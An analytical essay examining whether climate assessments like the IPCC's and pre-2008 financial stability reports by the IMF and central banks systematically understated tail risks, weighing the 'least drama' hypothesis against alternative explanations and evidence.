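Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer consider the 2007 decision an example of erring on the side of least drama. They trace this habit partly to emotion. A dramatic result provokes feelings that seem out of place in science, so researchers ask for more evidence before accepting it than for a dull one. An ordinary fear of being wrong would not explain this bias, because it would make researchers equally wary of estimates that were too high and too low.

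Between 2008 and 2011 two of the team conducted open-ended interviews, Keynyn Brysse with ozone scientists and O'Reilly with specialists on the West Antarctic ice sheet. The remarks by Jonathan Shanklin and Neil Harris about underplayed outcomes came from these interviews. Harris suggested that one reason was the treatment of Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter in the IPCC's 1995 report that attributed global warming to human activity. The fossil fuel industry "absolutely vilified" Santer, and Harris thought this had made scientists on later assessments much more cautious.

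Brysse's team argue that such attacks are effective because they push scientists in a direction they already favour. Many researchers will stand up to outsiders who want them to betray their values, but restraint is one of those values, so a critic who demands more of it is harder to resist.

Their main example of an attack is the reaction to NASA's 1992 warning about Arctic ozone. Like the *Washington Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* criticized NASA, calling the affair "another blow to the credibility of the space agency". It also predicted that the warning might help people in the White House who wanted to delay action on ozone. Some of the criticism came from scientists. Melvyn Shapiro, of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, implied that the warning was "Chicken Little research".

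This episode is better evidence for outside pressure than for an internal norm. NASA's scientists made their measurements in January and the agency issued its warning on 3 February, so restraint can't have delayed the warning much. NASA became cautious only after the attacks. It had also issued a press release, which didn't need a large panel's agreement.

The debate over the extinction of the dinosaurs is more persuasive evidence of an internal norm, since no industry had a stake in it. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a giant meteorite had caused the extinction. One opponent, Anthony Hallam, wrote in 1981 that it was "intuitively more satisfying" to look for causes among familiar phenomena. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues would prefer an explanation that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Scientists described this preference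 for familiar explanations themselves, so there is no need to infer it from their errors.

Geologists, however, had associated sudden catastrophes with miracles and religion since the nineteenth century, and came to regard gradual change as the properly scientific explanation. Brysse's team acknowledge that physicists and chemists don't share this history. They think a broader scepticism towards drama affects those fields too, but the dinosaur debate cannot show that.

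### Other explanations for the same caution

The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) put more weight on career incentives. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer. He also had the impression that scientists who preached caution did better at winning research funding. He called this the "John Mercer effect" and described the resulting reluctance to speak plainly as scientific reticence.

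Hansen accepted that caution has merits but thought too much of it was dangerous if delay could lock in a disaster. Brysse's team initially objected that a wish to avoid mistakes would not explain why the mistakes lean one way. Hansen later answered that scientists fear "crying wolf" more immediately than they fear "fiddling while Rome burns", and the team agreed, which makes his account and theirs hard to separate. Records of grants and promotions could show whether alarming predictions harm careers, but Hansen offered only his own observations.

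Ross Garnaut, who reviewed climate policy for Australia, suggested in 2011 that scientists dislike straying far from their colleagues' estimates. Brysse and colleagues reject this as an explanation for underestimates, because such reluctance should produce errors on both sides of the average. But their objection works only if the average is about right. If it starts too low, estimates that stay close to it will also be too low.

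That seems to have happened with West Antarctica. The *Discerning Experts* team found that early glaciologists' belief in a stable ice sheet anchored assessments for decades. The numbers published in 2007 still matched that view, even though satellite data had undermined it. So Garnaut's explanation may fit the ice sheet better than Brysse's team allow.

William Freudenburg and Violetta Muselli blamed the bias on uneven attacks on scientists. People who deny or doubt climate change loudly challenge alarming findings, and few people challenge reassuring ones, so scientists may take positions more cautious than their evidence warrants. Brysse's team think this contributes to the bias but can't explain all of it, because the attacks were fiercest in the United States and the IPCC draws its authors from many countries. They add that the pattern began before the 2009 theft of British climate scientists'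 emails.

Political pressure against alarm began much earlier, which makes the timing less of a problem for Freudenburg and Muselli than it appears. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected a sea-level rise of 1.4 to 2.2 metres by 2100. In a National Academy of Sciences report the same year, the oceanographer Roger Revelle projected about 0.7 metres. The Reagan administration used the lower estimate to dismiss the agency's report as alarmist.

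Revelle's figure now looks more accurate for 2100, so the administration may have been right about the central estimate. But Revelle had also warned that a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would flood ports, river deltas and parts of many great cities. The executive summary of the academy's report, which a staff member drafted, included almost none of his findings. Officials who read only the summary would have missed his warning about this tail risk.

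IPCC authors' strong preference for computer models based on physical processes may best explain the 2007 decision. They had no model they trusted for any acceleration of the ice, so they left it out of the headline numbers, "in effect assigning it a value of zero", as *Discerning Experts* puts it. The models could represent the extra snow that lowers sea level but not the faster flow that raises it, so the omission pushed the range down. If the missing process had been one that lowers sea level, the same preference would have made the range too high.

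This would also explain why the interviewees didn't mention pressure to agree. They could have followed their usual standards for evidence without wanting to avoid drama. The result would be the same for a planner building a sea wall, but the remedy would be different, because encouraging scientists to be braver would do little if the report's rules gave them nowhere to put a rough estimate.

### Who writes the report, and who summarises it

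*Discerning Experts* also covers assessments of acid rain and ozone, and some of its examples have little to do with scientists' temperaments. In 1975, scientists working for the US Department of Transportation concluded that a large fleet of supersonic aircraft would seriously threaten the ozone layer. Department officials wrote the executive summary, which focused on the negligible effects of a fleet of about 30 aircraft and played down the large fleet. The scientists objected, but too late to undo the damage.

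The choice of authors can also matter. Panels often seek objectivity through a "balance of bias", the book's term for including people with different leanings so that their errors cancel out. But organisers may exclude experts who have taken a public position on policy. They may therefore leave out a scientist who is worried enough to call for action but include a colleague who has kept quiet.

Excluding experts who have spoken out could remove the people most concerned about tail risks. It could also remove outspoken opponents of regulation, so the direction of any bias depends on who has spoken out. Even so, when a panel leaves out a knowledgeable expert or a difficult topic, readers may assume there was nothing important to say. The book describes this as a way assessments can create ignorance.

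### How strong is the evidence for a norm?

Shanklin and Harris are both ozone scientists. Harris contributed to the IPCC's second and third reports, but neither man witnessed the decision about ice flow in the fourth. The IPCC authors involved in that decision defended it. Brysse's team chose which remarks to quote from a larger set of interviews, so a reader can't tell from two quotations how common such views were.

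The team also had no control group. To show that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic claims, a researcher would need to compare dramatic claims with undramatic ones that are equally uncertain. One could list the poorly understood processes that IPCC authors considered, separate those that would worsen climate change from those that would lessen it, and check whether the first kind was left out more often. The dinosaur debate is only one example, and the team chose it because it fits their argument.

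The argument is also partly circular. Brysse and colleagues start from studies that found more underestimates than overestimates in climate projections, and they propose the norm to explain the difference. The same low projections can't also serve as independent evidence that the norm exists. Even if those comparisons hold up, the underestimates could also result from anchoring, political attacks or reliance on incomplete models.

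The publications are less independent than their number suggests. Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 critique, the 2012 study of the writing teams, the least-drama paper and *Discerning Experts*, and Naomi Oreskes and O'Reilly worked on the last three. Their closeness to the subject gave them access and expertise, but Oppenheimer had been a party to the dispute he was investigating. The least-drama paper presents its idea as a hypothesis and asks for further research, and *Discerning Experts* does not claim that its largely American cases are representative.

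## How the IPCC's projections and its coverage of high warming have held up

The least-drama hypothesis starts from comparisons between old climate projections and later measurements. If the IPCC habitually played down bad news, the climate should have changed faster than its reports projected. Nearly all of these comparisons test the central estimate and reveal little about the tail, but they can still show whether the panel generally errs in one direction.

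### Sea level

Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues (2007), in *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections*, checked the IPCC's 2001 report against measurements since 1990. Temperature had risen by 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range. Satellites showed the sea rising by 3.3 millimetres a year, while the report's best estimate was less than 2. They concluded that the IPCC had not exaggerated the change and might have underestimated it, especially for sea level, but cautioned that the record was short.

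The caution about temperature was justified. With data to 2010, Potsdam Institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* put the warming trend back near the centre of the projections. Sea level was still rising faster than projected, at 3.3 millimetres a year against 1.9. A follow-up study, covered in Mongabay's *Watery world sea level rising 60 percent faster than predicted* (2012), also found the temperature projections broadly accurate, but suggested that the sea-level projections "may be systematically biased low".

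The Copenhagen Diagnosis, a 2009 update on climate research by 26 scientists, put sea-level rise about 80% above past IPCC projections. Rahmstorf co-wrote it and it used the same satellite record, so this figure adds little independent evidence. It also reported that the area of Arctic sea ice that melted in the summers of 2007 to 2009 was about 40% greater than the average model projection. This finding was separate, but it covered only three summers and again tested a central estimate.

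Rahmstorf's team attributed most of the rapid rise to the expansion of sea water and to melting glaciers outside the polar regions. The IPCC's models included both processes, and its central estimate was too low mainly because it underestimated them. The rapid rise therefore does not show that the IPCC had underestimated the danger of a collapsing ice sheet.

The IPCC's sea-level projections look more accurate over a longer record. Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf compared its second report, published in 1996, with 30 years of satellite data. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC's most likely figure was a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so its figure for everything else must have been about a centimetre too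 high. The central estimate was close partly because these errors offset each other. The larger error concerned the ice sheets, which are also what could cause a catastrophic rise.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compared projections from several IPCC reports with observations and found errors in both directions. In *Real Climate on My Letter to Nature Geosciences*, Pielke (2008) wrote that observed temperatures were at the low end of the 1990 report's range but the high end of the 2001 report's. The 1990 report had overstated sea-level rise and the 2001 report had understated it. *Global temperature trends and IPCC* (Pielke 2013) extended the temperature comparison to 2012.

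| IPCC report | Observed warming rate, 1990–2012, as a share of the projected rate | Observed sea-level rise against the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 47% | lower |
| Second (1996) | 91% | 9 cm against almost 8 cm |
| Third (2001) | 80% | 3.3 mm a year against 1.9 mm |
| Fourth (2007) | 80% | no comparable test |

The IPCC's 1990 projections look exaggerated, while its 2001 projections for sea level look too low. The choice of years also affects the result. Pielke and the Potsdam researchers both checked the 2001 report against NASA's temperature record, but Pielke found less warming than projected and the Potsdam researchers found about as much as projected. Pielke's data ran two years longer, and the two analyses probably also used different lines from the IPCC's projections. In 2009 Pielke objected that sea level had "flattened since 2006", which RealClimate (2009), a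 blog by climate scientists, disputed. Three years of data were too few to settle the matter, and NASA researchers have since found that the rate of rise doubled over three decades.

Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, tested both the central estimates and the ranges of regional projections from the IPCC's fifth report against satellite data. After most of the natural variability was removed, the observations fell within the 90% range across 96% of the ocean's area. Neighbouring patches of ocean tend to rise together, so they are not independent tests, but the comparison gives no sign that the range was too narrow. For the part of the rise that comes from added mass, such as meltwater, the projections tended to be too high. These results are evidence against a continuing bias towards low sea-level projections, at least over the few decades of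 satellite data.

### Temperature

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2001, including those in the first three IPCC reports. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

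A temperature projection can fail because the model misjudges how the climate responds or because its authors misjudge future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather's team compared warming with forcing, which measures how strongly greenhouse gases and other influences push the planet's energy balance. They calculated

implied warming = *F* × Δ*T* / Δ*F*,

where Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* the change in forcing from human activity, and *F* the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. If a model projects 50% too much warming only because its forcing rises 50% too fast, the two errors cancel and it still passes. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

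Correcting for errors in projected forcing matters most for the projections that critics call alarmist. The IPCC's 1990 report projected that forcing would rise 55% faster than it did. James Hansen's 1988 middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because he expected more methane and halocarbons than there turned out to be. Halocarbons are industrial gases that governments soon began to phase out.

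Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. This is the best evidence against a general bias in either direction, although five of the 17 projections came from Hansen's group. Correcting for differences between assumed and actual forcing also tests the models more than the reports. A minister who relied on the 1990 report would have expected too much warming, whatever the cause. Because the study compared one trend per projection, it cannot show whether anyone assigned the right probability to extreme warming.

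### How often IPCC reports mention high warming

A panel could get its central estimate right and still neglect the tail by hardly discussing it. Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, tried to measure this by counting every temperature written in a form such as "3 °C" in IPCC reports from 2013 to 2019. They compared the counts with a published estimate of how probable each level of warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. At 700 parts per million, warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but received just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a 10% probability and received less than 1% of the mentions.

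The mismatch that Jehn and colleagues report depends heavily on the concentration they assume. They write that the world would reach about 550 parts per million if governments carried out their stated policies. At that level, the mismatch largely disappears if the count leaves out the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C, which governments had requested. The paper's most striking numbers assume much higher concentrations.

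*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) extended the count to reports published up to April 2022. The IPCC's first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2 °C about equally often. In the sixth, only 14% of mentions were of temperatures above 2 °C, although existing policies were projected to lead to 2.5 to 2.9 °C of warming by 2100. The special report on 1.5 °C explains little of this shift, since excluding it lowers the share of mentions that refer to 1.5 °C only from 49% to 45%.

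The researchers also checked a sample of 60 mentions of each temperature by hand. For temperatures up to 4 °C, about 70 to 90% of the mentions referred to global warming. Above 4 °C, only 10 to 40% did, and the rest referred to other things, such as local temperatures. The reports therefore discuss extreme global warming even less than the raw counts suggest.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the paper also appeared, a commenter objected that most studies of climate impacts use RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions that implies about 4.3 °C of warming. A search for temperatures would miss any passage that referred to the scenario only by name. Jehn replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, a much smaller change than the shift in temperatures. This answers the objection about the trend, but the reports may already have covered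 high warming extensively under the scenario's name. Another suggestion was to check how many mentions of low temperatures appear near phrases such as "Paris Agreement", which would show how often the reports were repeating a political target.

Counts like these measure how often a report mentions a level of warming, which is only loosely related to how well it describes the risks. An IPCC report could mention 1.5 °C far more often than 4 °C and still describe a 4 °C world thoroughly in one chapter. A better sign of neglect is the IPCC's observation in its fifth assessment that few studies had estimated the total impact of warming above 3 °C.

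### The argument over "Climate Endgame"

Luke Kemp, who worked on both counts, also led *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which argues more broadly for studying the worst outcomes. The paper defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption to critical systems such as food. It suggests that warming could contribute to one by provoking wars, by causing food, water and financial systems to fail together, or by leaving societies too weak to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

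Their paper is a research agenda and assigns no probability to these outcomes, but it gives reasons to think high warming is plausible. Emissions were on course to cause 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100, and the paper cites an 18% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5 °C. They attribute the neglect of such outcomes partly to the 1.5 and 2 °C targets, and partly to scientists' aversion to drama and the IPCC's consensus procedures. They also acknowledge that complex risks are harder to study.

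Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study catastrophe but deny that researchers neglect it. RCP8.5 and its successor accounted for roughly half of all scenario mentions in the impacts volumes of the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments, although many researchers now consider such high emissions implausible. The scenario that Burgess and colleagues consider a plausible high end would very likely bring 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. They cite estimates that this would cost about 2 to 15% of world economic output, in a world still much richer than today's.

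They also think exaggeration does harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, are more sympathetic to Kemp's agenda but warn that it could make people feel hopeless and do nothing.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues' *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) answers that a scenario describes emissions, and that counting scenarios does not show whether anyone has studied catastrophe. Lower emissions could still lead to high temperatures if the climate responds more strongly than expected. This is a reasonable point, since even the critics' preferred scenario includes warming above 3 °C, the level at which Kemp's team start to call climate change extreme.

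Their arithmetic is less convincing. They list five places where things could go wrong, from emissions to the way people respond, and suppose each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. But the 99% is invented, and the calculation assumes that a failure at any one stage would be enough. High emissions would presumably kill a quarter of humanity only if the climate both responded strongly and societies coped badly. If catastrophe required all five failures, and they were independent, the same 1% chances would give one in ten billion, but neither figure is a sensible estimate of the risk.

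The two sides' counts are compatible because IPCC reports can give too much space to an implausible emissions path and too little to catastrophe. A typical study might run RCP8.5 through a crop model and report the average yield loss without assessing whether governments would survive the resulting famine. RCP8.5 is useful for exploring tail risks, but authors who present it as business as usual treat an unlikely outcome as the central estimate and exaggerate the likely harm.

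### Could the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries heat from the tropics to the North Atlantic. Its collapse would cool northern Europe severely and shift the tropical rain belts. In its sixth assessment the IPCC judged that the circulation would very likely weaken, but expressed "medium confidence" that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

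More than 40 scientists challenged this judgement in Rahmstorf and Uotila's *Open Letter by Climate Scientists to the Nordic Council of Ministers* (2024). They wrote that the IPCC had underestimated the risk and that the circulation could pass a tipping point within the next few decades. They also found medium confidence "not reassuring". This is a fair complaint, because a confidence level is not a probability. But the signatories gave no probability either, and accepted that it was highly uncertain.

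They cited four studies as evidence that the IPCC had underestimated the risk. Three looked for statistical early warnings of a tipping point in records of the Atlantic. A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. One of the three, by Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, projected a collapse around the middle of the century. The fourth used an indicator based on the physics of the circulation.

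The statistical evidence now looks weaker. In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss whether the Atlantic circulation could collapse. One of the organisers, David Thornalley, had signed the open letter. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that statistical early-warning signals are not yet fit for real-world use, partly because they may produce false alarms. The specialists expected the circulation to weaken but disagreed about whether realistic warming could tip it into collapse. They also disagreed about whether it had weakened since 1850, and thought that about 20 years of direct measurements were too few to reveal a human influence.

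Climate models have not settled whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) will collapse. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two of ten simulations ended in a lasting collapse. That suggests a probability of 20%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 56%, even if the model were perfect. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026), one indicator puts the start of a collapse at about 2.5 °C of warming, compared with an earlier estimate of 4 °C. The world could reach 2.5 °C around 2060. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) cites one paper that infers only limited weakening from observations and another that projects a shutdown after 2100.

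Some of this research is compatible with the IPCC's judgement because it concerns when a collapse becomes unavoidable rather than when it happens. SMHI's *Nordic report highlights risks linked to AMOC tipping* (2026), from Sweden's meteorological institute, describes as "a serious possibility" that the circulation will pass a tipping point before 2100 and almost completely collapse in the following century. The open letter partly prompted that Nordic report, according to Arctic Centre's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation*. If a collapse became unavoidable in 2070 but happened in 2150, the IPCC's sentence would remain true, yet by 2070 it would already be too late to prevent the collapse. The signatories also made this point, and it is stronger than their claim about early warnings. Whether or not the IPCC misjudged the probability of a collapse by 2100,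 that date is a poor cutoff for assessing an irreversible change.

### Errors in the alarming direction

The IPCC's most notorious mistake was an exaggeration. In 2007 its working group on impacts wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The glaciers could not have melted nearly that fast. The working group had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010. Fewer officials would have read the claim because it appeared in a regional chapter and not in the summary. Still, the reviewers failed to remove a dramatic and badly sourced prediction.

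In the same assessment, the physical-science group left unreviewed estimates of faster ice flow out of its sea-level range, while the impacts group accepted a date that no peer-reviewed study supported. Different standards of evidence can explain both decisions, while a general aversion to drama explains only the first.

Some of the newest climate models also run too hot. Several of those available for the IPCC's 2021 report warm by more than 5 °C when carbon dioxide doubles, above the panel's very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The IPCC corrected for this by combining the models with observations and other evidence. Researchers who study impacts don't always do the same, and a study that runs RCP8.5 through one of the hottest models exaggerates the likely damage because it assumes both too much emissions growth and too much warming in response.

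The IPCC's temperature projections therefore haven't consistently understated warming, and the earliest ones were too high. Its 1996, 2001 and 2007 reports did tend to understate the risk from ice sheets. This is a narrower bias than the least-drama hypothesis predicts, but it affects the process most likely to produce a catastrophic rise in sea level.

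## The IMF and central banks before the 2008 financial crisis

Central bankers are less free than climate scientists to warn of disaster, because their warnings can help cause it. People who hear that a bank is in danger may withdraw their money and so bring it down. Before the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in trouble, published regular reports on threats to the financial system. These reports mentioned many of the weaknesses that later caused the crisis, but the officials who read them did not notice any warning that it was coming.

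### What the reports were for, and why a warning can backfire

A financial stability review is a periodic report on what could go wrong in a country's financial system. The Bank of England publishes one twice a year for financial firms, foreign authorities and the public. *A new approach to assessing risks to financial stability* (Haldane, Hall and Pezzini, 2007) explains that a central bank that does not supervise banks has few direct ways to keep them safe, so it relies heavily on telling people about risks. The IMF publishes two comparable reports, the *World Economic Outlook* on growth and inflation and the *Global Financial Stability Report* on markets and banks. It also assesses individual countries and discusses some risks confidentially with its board.

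Banks are fragile because they lend for years at a time with money they may have to repay tomorrow. If enough depositors and lenders want their money back at once, a bank has to sell its loans quickly and cheaply, and it may fail even if it would otherwise have survived. The main study of the IMF's warnings is the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). Almost all the national officials the office interviewed thought the IMF had to walk "a very fine line" between warning of a crisis and causing one. The IMF therefore delivered some sensitive messages privately and orally, and some of the recipients later admitted they couldn't remember them.

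Whether silence is safer than a public warning depends on the timing. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of a banking crisis. A warning would persuade banks to build up their reserves, cutting the chance to 3%, but it would also have a 4% chance of starting a panic. The total risk would then be about 6.9%, so silence would be safer. Two years earlier, when confidence was high, the same warning from the IMF might have had only a 0.5% chance of starting a panic. The total risk would then have been about 3.5%, and the warning would have been worth giving. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that fear of a run is a better excuse for silence during a panic than during a boom.

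The Evaluation Office found that the IMF's confidential discussions largely matched its public reports. If this fear had kept the IMF from warning publicly, the discussions should have been more alarming than the reports. In July 2007 IMF staff told the board that global growth would remain strong. In July 2008, two months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the board was told that "risks of a financial tail event have eased".

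### A resilient system with six weaknesses

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2006) said the Bank was responsible for assessing both the most likely outcome and "low probability events in the tail of the distribution". The report listed six vulnerabilities, including high household debt, rising corporate debt and the growing importance of a few very large financial institutions. But it said the "far and away the most likely outcome" was that none of them would cause trouble in the near term. Even if one did, the Bank thought the resulting losses were unlikely to erode British banks' capital significantly.

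The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (April 2007) began its overview with "The UK financial system remains highly resilient". It then said that years of stability had encouraged firms to take more risk, which made the whole system more vulnerable to a sudden change. The Bank also accurately described how things could go wrong. Lenders who sold their loans to investors had less reason to check the borrowers, investors relied too heavily on credit ratings, and buyers for these loans could suddenly disappear. All this was already happening with American subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit histories.

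Yet the Bank called the chance of distress at a large financial institution "remote". Its list of such institutions included Lehman Brothers and the Royal Bank of Scotland, which the British government had to rescue in October 2008. A table in the overview showed only how the probability and impact of each vulnerability had changed since the previous report. Readers could learn that a risk had risen slightly, but not whether it had gone from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 21%. The Bank said it reported changes because the level of a threat is much harder to judge than its direction.

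Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the April report. The NZ Herald called it a "stark warning". According to Naked Capitalism's *FT vs WSJ on Financial Stability Report* (2007), the *Financial Times* focused on the worrying parts, while the *Wall Street Journal* began its story with the claim that the financial system was "highly resilient". The Bank had reported the tail risk, but it put the reassurance first and gave no number to help readers weigh the two.

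A blunter report might not have changed much. In its October edition, after markets seized up that summer, the Bank of England (2007) recalled that it and other authorities had questioned the pricing of risk for some time. Its market contacts had agreed that investors were charging too little for taking risks, but they feared losing business if they acted on that view.

### Good news first at the IMF

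The IMF was more optimistic. In April 2006 it said the world economy was in the middle of "an extraordinary purple patch", and a year later it reported that the risks had declined. It worried that houses in rich countries were overpriced, but it mainly considered how a fall in prices would affect household spending and paid little attention to the banks. In April 2006, three months before American house prices peaked, it concluded that the effect of a housing slowdown on the financial sector was "likely to be limited", because few mortgage borrowers had defaulted in the past and lenders had passed much of the risk to investors.

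Several editions of the *Global Financial Stability Report* discussed complacent investors, complex securities and the danger that markets would dry up. But the Evaluation Office found that the IMF described these risks in general terms, without estimating their size, and alongside optimistic messages. Many of the national officials it interviewed had time to read only the executive summaries, and many did not read the stability report at all because it was so technical.

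The norm of balance contributed to the underreporting of tail risks. When IMF teams assessed the financial systems of rich countries, they typically tried to give what the Evaluation Office calls a "balanced" view by starting with something positive before acknowledging any risks. National officials complained that the IMF's country reports listed the good points first and then a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization", and asked how they were supposed to respond. A list like this can give a minor problem as much space as the collapse of the banking system.

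Iceland's banks grew from about the size of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost ten times that size. In 2007 IMF staff noted how large the banks were, but described Iceland's medium-term prospects as "enviable" and worried mostly that the economy might overheat. In August 2008 the IMF issued two reports on the country, a fairly reassuring one about the banks and an alarming one about the economy. The three largest banks collapsed that October.

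The IMF did, however, give great prominence to a tail risk. It warned clearly and repeatedly that large trade imbalances could lead to a sudden fall in the dollar and a global recession. The crisis that came was a different one, and investors fled to the dollar. These warnings are evidence against a general aversion to dramatic predictions at the IMF. The Evaluation Office instead suggests that staff showed confirmation bias, noticing evidence for the danger they already expected and overlooking evidence for others.

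### The people who did see it coming

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, gave one of the clearest warnings at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. He argued that financial innovation, which was supposed to spread risk, could make the financial system more dangerous in some conditions. He said that fund managers had growing incentives to take risks and that a loss of confidence could stop banks from lending to one another. He advised preparing for a "low probability but highly costly downturn".

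The IMF put the speech on its website, but Rajan's concerns had no effect on its research plans or main reports. The explanation the Evaluation Office heard most often was that colleagues thought the scenario was unlikely. Rajan had said so himself, but argued that they should prepare for it anyway. Others told the office that some people at the IMF resented his taking the lead on financial issues.

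The Bank for International Settlements in Basel serves as a bank for central banks. Even earlier, in 2002 and 2003, its economists Claudio Borio, Philip Lowe and William White urged central banks to take account of rapid growth in credit and asset prices when setting interest rates. National officials later named White among the most worried outsiders and admitted that they had mostly ignored such people. One official said that "neither we nor the IMF staff exercised imagination".

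Some IMF board members and staff dissented too. In spring 2005 a member of its board described the staff's favourable assessment as "the calm before the storm". Another board member compared Iceland to a hedge fund, because it was borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. In 2006 most of the staff who reviewed a draft of the stability report doubted its claim that financial innovation was making banks more resilient.

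These warnings look impressive partly because the Evaluation Office chose them after the crisis. It did not count the predictions of disaster from the same years that proved wrong, so its list can't show whether the IMF would have done better by heeding every pessimist. But the IMF could have published Rajan's scenario, with a rough probability and an estimate of the damage, without endorsing it as a forecast.

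### What the 2011 evaluation found

The evaluation focused on 2004 to 2007 and covered 39 countries and the European Union. The team read internal and published documents and held interviews, focus groups and workshops with IMF staff, board members, national officials and private financiers. They compared these sources with one another and discarded unusual views unless they found further support for them. This is a sensible safeguard, but it carries some risk of overlooking dissenters, as the IMF had done.

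The team put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to reason from shared assumptions without questioning them. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. They were also sometimes in awe of the American and British authorities, who had more data and large teams of economists. The IMF recommended the two countries' approach to financial regulation to other countries.

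The IMF's departments shared little information with each other. Nearly half of the survey respondents in the departments that dealt with individual countries seldom or never used the IMF's own stability report. Reviewers from other departments usually saw drafts too late to change them much. The economists who studied housing, banks and trade imbalances each understood part of the problem, but nobody was responsible for combining their findings.

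The evidence of self-censorship most closely matches the least-drama hypothesis. Several senior staff members said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Staff reported that views tended to "gravitate toward the middle", and that nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Many also thought there were limits to how far they could criticise the IMF's largest shareholders, partly because "you're owned by these governments".

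IMF staff reported no direct pressure from the United States over the content of their assessments, although the US government declined repeated requests for a full review of its financial system. Some other large, rich countries pushed the IMF to tone down criticism, and one staff member described the final meetings with a government as "negotiation sessions on language". Even so, the Evaluation Office concluded that political constraints were not a major factor, with the possible exception of self-censorship.

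After the financial crises of the 1990s, the IMF set up a regular exercise to identify vulnerable countries, but applied it only to emerging markets. Leaving out rich countries is hard to explain by economic theory alone, and some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those countries that they were on the list. In the September 2007 exercise, the IMF rated every emerging country that later needed one of its programmes as having medium or high vulnerability. This result means little without knowing how many countries got the same rating and came through unharmed. In 2009 IMF staff found that a new version, using data from 2006, would have flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland, but they had designed it after the crisis, when they already knew what to look for.

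IMF staff accepted that they had failed to warn of the crisis but disputed parts of the diagnosis. In their formal reply, IMF (2011), they objected that groupthink is "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had considered contrary views but wrongly judged the mainstream evidence to be stronger. They also pointed out that financial experts from many backgrounds had missed the crisis, while those the evaluation praised for their foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. This counts against the idea that a more diverse staff would have solved the problem.

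The staff also resisted the recommendation that the IMF err more often on the side of emphasising risks. They feared economists would list dangers as a formality, producing more false alarms and making governments pay less attention. The objection is reasonable, but the IMF was already producing such lists. Another recommendation was that the official summaries of board discussions better reflect minority views. Staff answered that these summaries are designed to emphasise consensus, but that emphasis was the problem the recommendation was meant to address.

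### What the Federal Reserve said in private

The evidence from the IMF is mixed, because most of its staff did not see the danger and some who did could not get it into the reports. At the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, the main problem seems to have been that officials did not see the danger. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, studied transcripts of the committee that sets American interest rates. These are better evidence than later interviews because they record what officials told one another at the time.

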